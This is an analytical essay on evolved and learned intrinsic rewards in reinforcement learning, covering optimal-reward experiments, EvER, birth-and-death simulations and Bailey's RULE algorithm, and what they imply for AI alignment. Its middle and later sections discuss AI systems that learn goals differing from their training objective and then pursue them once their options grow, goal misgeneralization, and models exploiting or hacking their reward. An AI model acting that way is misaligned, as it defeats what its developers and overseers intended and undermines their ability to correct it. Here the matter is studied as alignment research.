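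Psychologists would call this play intrinsically motivated, because the agent gets nothing from it except the activity itself. Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating and playing both merely predict reproductive success, though eating is more closely tied to it. Their account also explains why curiosity in animals doesn't need repeated pairing with food. If play helped in most of the environments an animal's ancestors lived in, selection could make play rewarding from birth, and the animal would then learn where its own boxes are.

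### Rewards that make up for an agent's limits

The largest difference came from an agent with a poor memory. It lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see the worm only when they shared a cell, and it didn't remember which corridors it had just checked. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate about one worm, while an agent acting at random ate about 61. The rewarded agent's model of the world predicted worms where the agent had found them before, so it kept going to the wrong places and got stuck.

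Singh and colleagues then added a reward for any action the agent hadn't taken recently in its present cell:

r = 0.147 × (1 if fed, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action there. With these weights, which came from the search, the agent ate about 409 worms. Unlike a bonus of 1/√N, this reward never fades, and here it shouldn't, because the agent has to go on searching for as long as it lives.

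Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used this experiment to support the general explanation that a designer gains by giving an agent an objective different from the designer's own when that objective can offset the agent's limits. They tested several kinds of limit. In one world, the agent couldn't tell two dark cells in the middle of the grid apart. In another, a fan blew the agent away from the worm in a way that its model couldn't represent. In that second world, the search gave a negative weight to places where the agent's predictions were often wrong, so the agent learned to go around them.

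| Worms per 10,000 steps | Random | Reward for eating only | Best inner reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

In the hidden-worm world, the comparison agent keeps track of the corridors it has checked. In the other two worlds, it takes the best route around the difficult cells. The best inner reward did better on the hidden worm in these runs than in the shorter lifetimes, possibly because these runs lasted 200,000 steps. It made up for much of the missing memory, but not all.

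Varying the planning depth shows most clearly how the benefit of an inner reward depends on the agent's ability. The agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm was farther away than that, every plan earned zero under the designer's own reward, and the agent chose at random. At depth 0, no reward could help because the agent didn't plan at all. At depth 8 or more, the designer's own reward was already the best one, because the worm was never more than eight steps away. At depths in between, the inner reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further.

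### What would follow for an unlimited agent

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's objective. Singh and colleagues cite a similar result by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about human desires. In evolutionary terms, the best desire for a creature that fully understood how the world works would be to have as many descendants as possible, but a creature without that understanding does better if it also values eating and sex for their own sake.

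The case for separate inner rewards therefore weakens as agents become more capable. An old inner reward may even make a more capable agent perform worse. The inner reward for the hidden worm gives nearly seven times as much weight to unfamiliar actions as to eating, so an agent that could see the worm might still take detours, though Sorg and colleagues didn't test this.

However, no real agent is close to unlimited in this sense. Depth 8 was enough because the grid had nine cells. An animal's offspring may arrive years after the behaviour that made them possible, and their survival depends on weather, rivals and predators. Under those conditions, even a very capable agent could benefit from a direct reward for eating.

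### Searching more efficiently

Trying every reward function takes a lot of computation. Giving each of the 3,240 functions in the hungry-thirsty world a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, and a reliable average requires many lifetimes per function. But picking one function out of 3,240 takes only about 12 bits of information. A score that arrives once per lifetime could therefore be enough to choose a reward function while being far too sparse for an agent to learn how to act from it.

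*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds small programs and keeps those that work best. With only hunger and thirst as inputs, the evolved reward functions beat the best one from the exhaustive search because they weren't restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved them slightly, and up to four inputs of pure noise slowed the search only a little. These early results come from one small world, but they suggest that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which features matter.

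Other methods use gradients. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, adjusted the inner reward during the agent's lifetime, as it learned. Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network to produce the reward, adjusting its parameters to increase the task reward that agents collected over a lifetime of many episodes. The learned rewards led new agents to explore first and then use what they had found. They also worked for agents whose actions had been relabelled and for agents with a different learning algorithm, where copying a trained policy would have failed. A reward that favours certain outcomes still applies when an agent's actions have different effects, but a policy that records which actions to take does not.

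### Rewarding agents for their genes

A designer who controls the simulation can also skip the upper level and reward agents for fitness directly. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called EvER. If k(i, j) is the fraction of genes that agents i and j have in common, agent i receives at every step

rᵢ = Σⱼ k(i, j)

summed over all living agents, including itself. When it dies, it receives one last reward, the discounted sum of what its genes will earn in other agents from then on.

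Suppose an agent has two young, each with half its genes, and no other relatives. Its reward is 1 + ½ + ½ = 2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 if all three live on. If the agent's death would leave enough food for five such young to survive instead of two, the return from dying is 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25, so the agent should die.

Agents trained this way lived on a grid where they could collect food, attack their neighbours and produce exact copies of themselves. At first they learned to survive and to attack any agent they met. Once they could find enough food to breed, they often killed their own relatives. Later they learned to spare their kin, and the average lifespan reached its peak. Finally, old agents that could no longer breed began to let younger relatives kill and eat them. This shortened the average lifespan but increased the population.

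Abrantes and colleagues compared their method, EvER, with an evolutionary algorithm that mutates whole networks and keeps the better ones. EvER produced larger populations, and when families from both methods shared a world, those from the evolutionary algorithm quickly died out. The comparison probably overstates EvER's advantage, because the other algorithm was not designed for worlds in which several populations adapt to one another. EvER's agents could also see how closely they were related to each neighbour, which is help that an animal lacks.

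The reward is dense, and it stays close to the top-level objective without any search for proxies. But it requires a program that reads every genome and keeps counting copies of an agent's genes after its death, which is possible only in a simulation. Because the reward counts only those copies, it can lead to peaceful family life for a while and then to cannibalism, even if the designer hoped only for the former.

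### Evolving rewards through births and deaths

Unlike these experiments, which all used a hand-written fitness function, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) uses none. Its simulated animals gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and by staying alive. Low energy and old age make death more likely, and high energy makes a birth more likely. A child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of the parent's reward function, but its network starts untrained, so it has to learn how to behave. A reward function becomes common only if the animals that learn from it leave more descendants.

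The reward function has two inherited weights:

r = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (size of the motor action)

Both weights started near zero and could range from −10 to 10. The researchers ran the simulation five times, each for about ten million steps and 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, nearly every food weight became positive, and most exceeded 4, even though nothing in the program specified that food was good.

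Kanagawa and Doya expected the action weights to evolve into a small penalty, something like fatigue, because moving uses energy. This happened in three runs, but in the other two the animals evolved a large positive reward for moving. The researchers suggest that this reward helps newborns, which would otherwise receive no reward until they happened to touch food, and that it may hinder animals once they know how to forage.

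With a motor output of 50, an action weight of 1 gives an animal a reward of 0.5 per step for moving. The animals ate about once every 1,000 steps, so a food weight of 5 gave only about 0.005 per step. An animal with these weights would get about 99% of its reward from moving. It might stay alive mainly because it runs into food by moving so much.

The environment also affected which rewards evolved. In a smaller world with dense food, the food weights stayed close to zero, probably because animals survived regardless of what they found rewarding. When food moved from corner to corner, the action weights became mostly negative in all five runs. Weights for poor or poisonous food were less stable than those for ordinary food. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends the approach to a world with predators, where animals can also inherit rewards tied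 to what they sense around them.

A simulation without a fitness function still depends on its designer's choices. Kanagawa and Doya had to choose the rules for birth, death and energy, and when they doubled the energy used by movement, the population died out in all ten test runs. They also decided that rewards could depend only on food and movement, so their animals could not have evolved a desire for offspring. The simulation therefore can't show whether selection would have favoured one.

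### What human evolution may imply about AI

Some researchers regard the human case as a warning. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and that this objective may differ from the one used in training. Their example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people who pursue other things. Part of their explanation resembles Sorg and colleagues' account of limited agents. An infant that cared only about its genetic fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its chances of having descendants, whereas one that dislikes pain can tell immediately that a stubbed toe is bad.

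Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, draws a stronger conclusion in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argues that natural selection applied a simple, exact criterion, success at passing on genes, for a very long time without producing creatures that pursue it. The difference between wanting sex and wanting children hardly mattered while sex reliably led to children, but it became visible when people invented contraception. An AI system might likewise do what its developers want while its options are limited, then pursue something else when it has new ones.

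The experiments on optimal rewards support part of this argument. A fitness-based reward was available in Singh and colleagues' search, but the search selected a different one, so selection for fitness can favour creatures that want something else. This was not a failure of selection, because the selected reward increased fitness in the environments where the search took place. The danger Yudkowsky describes arises only when the environment or the agent's abilities change. Sorg and colleagues tested this on a small scale by swapping the best rewards for the dark room and the fan, and both worked nearly as well as the originals. However, the two environments were very similar, and neither offered anything comparable to contraception.

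### Whether fitness was ever a target

In the 2023 essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits in particular environments. Thick fur may spread in a cold climate and thin fur in a hot one, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours each. Nothing in this process pushes animals towards a general desire for fitness, so Sotala rejects the premise that evolution aimed at fitness and failed. On his view, people still largely do what selection shaped them to do, such as seek food, company and status.

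This is a good correction to the claim that evolution failed at something, but it does little to reassure a designer. The same description applies to training, where a reward measures how strongly a behaviour is reinforced and the trained agent need not care about the reward itself. Unlike evolution, the designer has a target. If training only strengthens whatever worked in the training environment, the designer still has to make sure that what worked there is what they wanted.

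In *Evolution Solved the Alignment Problem*, also from 2023, Jacob Cannell accepts fitness as the standard and argues that humans meet it. He reasons that a species that invented agriculture, medicine and contraception could not have grown to about eight billion members if its desires had drifted very far from reproduction.

One reply is that selection acts on the relative success of genes rather than on population size. If every family doubles in size, no gene becomes more common relative to the others. Another is that the growth may not last. The United Nations' 2024 population estimates show that women in more than half of all countries have fewer than 2.1 children on average, the number that would keep the population steady. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before, and after five generations the population is about 19% of its original size. In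 addition, few men donate to sperm banks as often as they can, although this would be an easy way to have many descendants.

Cannell and his critics can both be right, because his evidence is about results so far and they care about what people would do with more options. Human desires have kept people reproducing through several technological revolutions but may stop doing so in the next one. For an AI system, the useful question is how long an imperfect match between its inner rewards and its top-level objective would last, and whether anyone could correct it in time.

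Quintin Pope makes a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, from the same year. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not. Pope argues that humans advanced suddenly for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Evolution could change brains only through genes, and most of what each person learned was lost at death until culture allowed it to build up. AI developers adjust the whole network directly, so training doesn't lose learning in this way, and AI can't make a similar sudden advance by starting to retain it.

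Pope also questions the usual comparison between the ancestral environment and the modern one. Someone who grows up with ice cream today learns to like it because eating it is rewarding. This is more like a new training run with different data than a finished system failing in a new environment.

In terms of the optimal reward formula, evolution searched over reward functions r and left each brain to learn its own policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer writes r and training acts directly on the policy. The gap between fitness and human desires therefore corresponds most closely to the gap between a designer's task metric and the training reward, which the designer can at least read. This partly supports Pope's side of the disagreement. But developers compare reward functions and training methods by their test results and keep the best, so AI development also has an outer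 search, as evolution does. Even without that search, an agent trained directly on the right reward can learn to pursue something else.

### A wrong goal learned from a correct reward

Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an experiment in which such a gap arose without evolution. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit several coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it shared the world with an expert that always took the correct route, and it learned to visit the spheres in the right order.

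The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still moved skilfully and avoided obstacles, but it followed the partner from one wrong sphere to the next and lost reward throughout. It had learned to follow its partner, which during training had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order.

As in CoinRun, the training environment had not separated two goals. Defenders of current training methods can fairly say that this is easy to fix once someone notices it. A few training episodes with a bad partner might have been enough, just as a few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun. But it is hard to know in advance which two goals to separate, because an open environment contains a great many pairs.

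The agent's observations included its reward, so it had enough information to notice that following its partner was a mistake. But its training was over, so the losses no longer changed its policy.

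## Letting the reward function change as the environment changes

More training could have corrected the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres, because its reward was still right. An agent whose reward no longer suits its environment is harder to correct, since more training only makes it better at earning that reward. Bailey tried to solve this by letting both the agent's behavior and its reward function change. His simulated animals never stop learning, and each mother passes a slightly revised reward function to her offspring.

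### A simulated ecosystem with seven rewards

The animals, which Bailey calls Ents, share a patch of ground with plants that grow from light. An Ent can live for up to 200 seconds of simulated time and chooses its actions 50 times a second. It uses energy to move, grow and stay alive, and gets that energy by eating plants, processed fruit or other Ents. It dies if it loses too much body mass. An Ent that is large enough and has enough stored energy can become ready to give birth, and then gives birth when another Ent touches it.

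All the Ents share one neural network, which learns from all their experience. If the population dies out, the experiment ends, so the Ents can't learn from extinction and try again.

An Ent's reward at each step has seven parts:

R = f θ_food + b θ_birth + p θ_pain + ΔC₁θ₁ + ΔC₂θ₂ + ΔC₃θ₃ + ΔC₄θ₄

Here f is the mass of food eaten, b is the number of offspring produced, and p measures pain, which includes bites, collisions and dying before the maximum lifespan. The last four terms reward changes in an Ent's holdings of four "currencies", things Ents can give to one another. The fourth is coins, which the program drops on the ground.

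Each θ is a coefficient that sets how much its part of the reward counts. The coefficients start at 0.3 for food, 1 for birth, 0.3 for coins and 0.1 for each of the other currencies. The penalty for dying early is 1. The pain coefficient never changes, which gives the other six a fixed scale.

### How a mother revises the rewards

Bailey's algorithm is called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation). For each of the six adjustable parts, an Ent inherits a coefficient and a list of expectations from its mother. The list gives the total reward an Ent should have earned from that part by each age, in 20-second bands.

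When an Ent gives birth, RULE compares its totals with the expectations for its age. If a total is higher than expected, the offspring inherits a slightly higher coefficient and a slightly higher expectation. If it is lower, both go down. The size of each change is fixed, so a small difference from the expectation has the same effect as a large one.

Suppose a mother gives birth at the age of 70 seconds. She has earned 1.5 from food, and her inherited expectation was 2.0. She ate little because she spent her time on coins, from which she has earned more than expected. With Bailey's settings, her offspring inherits:

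- a food coefficient of 0.3 − 0.0095 = 0.2905
- a food expectation for that age of 2.0 − 0.62 = 1.38
- a coin coefficient of 0.3 + 0.0114 = 0.3114

RULE has increased the reward for the habit that kept the mother from eating, because it doesn't check whether coins did her any good. Differences in breeding correct this, because Ents that waste time on coins are less likely to become mothers and so pass on fewer revisions than Ents that eat and mate.

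The expectations limit how far a coefficient can move. If a family keeps earning the same amount from coins, its expectation comes to match that amount and the coefficient stops rising. Bailey found that when the changes to the coefficients were too large, the coefficients always ended up at their minimum or maximum.

The shared network receives no information about an Ent's own coefficients, so two Ents with different coefficients behave alike in the same situation. The coefficients influence behaviour only through training, which adjusts the network to all the Ents' rewards at once. Bailey describes this as a majority vote.

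The idea of inherited rewards is older than RULE. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) cites a 1991 study by Ackley and Littman in which agents inherited rewards that changed by mutation. In RULE, the changes follow the mother's experience instead of being random.

### A growing supply of useless coins

Coins don't benefit an Ent, and collecting them takes time and energy. Bailey still rewarded Ents for collecting them, to see whether the population could abandon a habit that its reward function encouraged.

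He first measured how many coins were fatal to Ents with a fixed policy, using ten constant rates of supply and ten runs at each. Up to 30 coins per ten-second cycle did no harm, while 50 or more always killed the population. Each death speeds up the decline because it leaves more coins for the remaining Ents to chase.

In the main experiment, the supply started at 10 coins per cycle and rose steadily. After 10,000 seconds it reached 107 coins at the slower rate of increase and 150 at the faster one. Runs could last 20,000 seconds, or 100 full lifetimes. The table gives the share of populations that survived and, where none did, the average time to extinction:

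| Condition | Faster rise | Slower rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 0% of 10 (5,020 s) | 0% of 10 (6,192 s) |
| Fixed policy, evolving bodies | 0% of 10 (3,920 s) | 0% of 10 (4,940 s) |
| Learning with a fixed reward | 0% of 10 (7,925 s) | 0% of 10 (9,970 s) |
| Learning with a fixed reward, evolving bodies | 0% of 10 (5,940 s) | 0% of 10 (8,930 s) |
| Learning with RULE | 83% of 12 | 80% of 10 |
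| Learning with RULE, evolving bodies | 0% of 12 (7,340 s) | 75% of 12 |

Learning with a fixed reward delayed extinction but never prevented it. With RULE, most populations survived, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. In the surviving populations, the coin coefficient fell from 0.3 to an average of 0.04 at the faster rise and 0.03 at the slower one, while the food and birth coefficients hardly changed. The Ents still picked up nearby coins, but they no longer left food or mates to get them.

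This adjustment takes many generations. The coefficient changes by 0.0114 per birth, so a family needs at least 23 downward steps to get from 0.3 to 0.04. Some populations died out even after their coefficients had fallen close to zero, which Bailey attributes to chance in small populations.

In the conditions with evolving bodies, offspring also inherited a mixture of their parents' genes for traits such as size and lifespan, with small random changes. At the slower rise, this produced the largest populations of any experiment. In the run that Bailey describes, the Ents became smaller and bred at a lower body mass, and their maximum lifespan fell from 200 to 118 seconds. Their population eventually grew large enough to collect nearly all the coins without dying out.

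At the faster rise, the same freedom to evolve caused all 12 populations to die out. Bailey suggests that when coins were plentiful, harmful combinations of genes hurt the population more than helpful ones benefited it, so it shrank before RULE could lower the coin reward enough.

### Vitamins, poisons and unfamiliar objects

Bailey then changed coins into "vitamins" that gave an Ent energy and made it more likely to reproduce. Six populations had stronger vitamins and six had weaker ones. All 12 survived, and the coin coefficient rose to its upper limit of 1. The food coefficient fell to 0.13 with the stronger vitamins and 0.04 with the weaker ones, as the Ents came to depend on vitamins and ate much less ordinary food.

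This dependence could be dangerous if the vitamins ran out, which Bailey did not test. A family with a food coefficient of 0.04 would need 28 upward steps to get back to 0.3, and starving Ents might die out before that many generations had passed.

The results for "poisons", which took away energy and made reproduction less likely, are harder to interpret. In the results table, 9 of 12 populations survived a weaker poison whose supply rose slowly, and none of 12 survived a stronger poison whose supply rose quickly. The discussion attributes the difference only to whether the Ents could adapt as fast as the harm increased. But the captions on the graphs of repeated runs describe the poison as "weaker" in both cases.

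Bailey's explanation is reasonable if the captions are right and only the speed differed. But if the table is right, the stronger poison took 2 units of energy per coin, twice what an Ent has at birth, while the weaker one took 0.5, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from that of strength.

Either way, RULE failed under one of the two conditions. In a May 2024 draft, which gave no survival rates, Bailey wrote that populations stayed viable in all the vitamin and poison experiments. The published paper keeps that sentence, although its table implies that 15 of the 24 populations exposed to poison died out.

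The last experiment used objects the Ents had never encountered. Bailey trained a population without coins and gave the coin coefficient a starting value of only 0.001. When he introduced useless coins, the coefficient stayed near zero for 20,000 seconds. When he introduced vitamins instead, it began to rise after one or two thousand seconds and reached 1 at about 15,000 seconds. He describes one run of each kind and none with an unfamiliar poison.

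RULE can't reward something that has no coefficient, so the reward function had to contain a part for coins before any coins appeared. Bailey considers adding a new part whenever the Ents meet something surprising enough, but doesn't work out how.

### Other explanations for the results

Bailey deliberately introduced the fault that RULE corrected. A population with the coin coefficient fixed at 0.04 from the start would have been a useful comparison. If it had also survived, the benefit would come from having the right coefficient, not from continuing to change it. The vitamin experiments are better evidence for RULE, because the same starting coefficient went up when coins helped and down when they didn't. A comparison with random mutations would also have shown how much the mother's experience contributes.

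The fixed reward may have failed partly because learning was short-sighted. Bailey used a discount factor of 0.99 with 50 steps per second, so an event 20 seconds (1,000 steps) away counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of its full value. Starving in 20 seconds therefore has a negligible effect on the discounted return compared with collecting a coin within reach.

Bailey says the Ents could have earned more under the fixed reward by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but they went extinct before learning to do so. With this discount factor, the longer life may not have had a higher discounted return. A discount factor closer to 1 might have helped some populations with a fixed reward survive, but it would also have made learning noisier.

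He concedes that Ents might discover better behaviour under a fixed reward if they could replay their failures many times. A single sparse, high-level reward might then be enough, he writes, though someone would still have to choose it. His case against sparse rewards is therefore strongest for populations that get only one attempt.

RULE could also create a new kind of reward hacking. If the Ents collected more of something than expected, its coefficient would rise, and they would earn more reward for the same behaviour. Bailey looked for this under constant conditions and found no systematic rise in the coefficients. He suggests that the need to survive limits this effect, since time spent on one activity is lost to others. He leaves open what would happen in a more complex world.

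### Whether survival replaces the choice of objective

Bailey did not want the modeller to define success permanently. In his simulation, survival defines success implicitly, because only Ents that behave well enough remain. He says the Ents avoid extinction "without being explicitly encouraged to survive", which is true of the population, since its size earns no reward. But each Ent loses 1 for dying early and initially earns 1 for each offspring, and Bailey adjusted the starting coefficients by trial and error until populations lasted.

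The inner rewards have some freedom. No program scores the Ents, and what helps an Ent survive depends partly on what the others do. Abrantes and colleagues observe that when agents evolve together, their evolved rewards have no clear fixed point. When bodies could evolve, small, short-lived coin collectors appeared that nobody had specified.

However, the test that decides which revisions spread never changes. Revisions spread if the Ents that carry them leave descendants, and, as in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the designer sets the rules for surviving and reproducing. These rules can contain faults, just as a reward function can. In an early version, Bailey accidentally reversed a sign in the calculation of the energy used by movement, so moving backwards produced energy. Instead of eating, the Ents learned to travel backwards in tight circles as fast as they could, which was a good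 strategy for survival under those rules.

With RULE, the designer therefore doesn't have to fix the inner rewards permanently, but the top-level objective is survival, and someone still has to decide what counts as survival. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes explicit rewards for the survival of an agent's genes. One version counts each distinct set of genes once, and another counts every living copy. If two agents have identical genes, the first version counts 1 and the second counts 2, so only the second rewards having more copies.

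A behavior that helps one animal's descendants may also harm the population. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), simulated organisms learn from a reward that includes a bonus for dividing. Learning can strengthen the habit of dividing even when repeated division damages the ecology they all depend on.

None of this is a serious problem if the aim is to model animals, as Bailey's was, because real animals also descend from those that survived. For a designer who wants something else, survival is only a proxy. The evolved coin collectors formed the largest populations, but their maximum lifespan was 41% shorter, so a designer who wanted the Ents to live long would have to consider that run a failure.

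The revised coefficients wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because they show what earns reward but not why rewarding it helped. Bailey imagines a population in which the food coefficient rises to 1 and the others fall, which would make eating look like the goal. But the coefficient might have risen because hungry Ents starved out a rival species that competed with them for space, and some other way of removing the rival might have worked equally well.

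Fixing one coefficient, as Bailey did with pain, gives only limited protection. At the start, an Ent needed more than three coins to make up for an early death. Once the coefficient for vitamins reached 1, a single vitamin was enough. A designer who wants to protect something with a fixed penalty therefore also has to limit how far the other rewards can rise.

### Revising rewards by a different standard

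A designer can keep selection by survival but make survival depend on the task. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents that contribute to successful attempts at a task gain wealth, and the wealthy ones become parents of new agents. Agents lose wealth when they act unhelpfully or stay inactive for a long time, and the program deletes any whose wealth falls below zero. This ties survival more closely to what the designer wants, as long as the wealth goes to agents that actually helped.

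Bailey suggests similar translations for RULE. For companies, money could stand in for energy and bankruptcy for death. For people who post on social media, audience size could stand in for reproduction. The choice of translation matters a lot. In the social media example, RULE would strengthen whatever attracted an audience, with the same harms as a reward for engagement.

The designer can also select inner rewards by a score. To encourage cooperation, *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) selected inner rewards by how much the whole group earned, but selected each agent's policy by how much that agent earned.

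Other methods revise rewards without births or deaths. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* trains neural networks in stages to reward increasingly complex behaviour, and its simulated robots learned to do front flips and run on one leg. In *Habitats* (2026), a language model plans each new generation of reward functions using measures of quality and diversity. Quality means how well the trained policies do on their own target rewards, so a varied set of policies could score well even if they had all mastered useless skills. If quality falls below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model has instructions to propose simpler rewards.

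*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises a language model's reward during training on creative writing and roleplay, where no program can check the answers. An AI agent examines the model's latest answers and their scores, then changes the scoring system if the model has learned to exploit it or if the scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Even a comprehensive fixed reward became unreliable as training went on. Revising the reward reduced reward hacking, and three judges rated the resulting answers highest among the methods compared.

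This is good evidence for revising a training reward, but the experiment still needed judges whose standard of quality the training could not change. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, similarly recommends giving up fixed objectives so that models can better reflect what users want in the long term. It warns that such models may forget earlier skills and must balance stability against the ability to change. A designer who follows this advice still needs a measure of what users want that the revisions don't change, in order to check whether the reward has adapted to users or drifted away from them.
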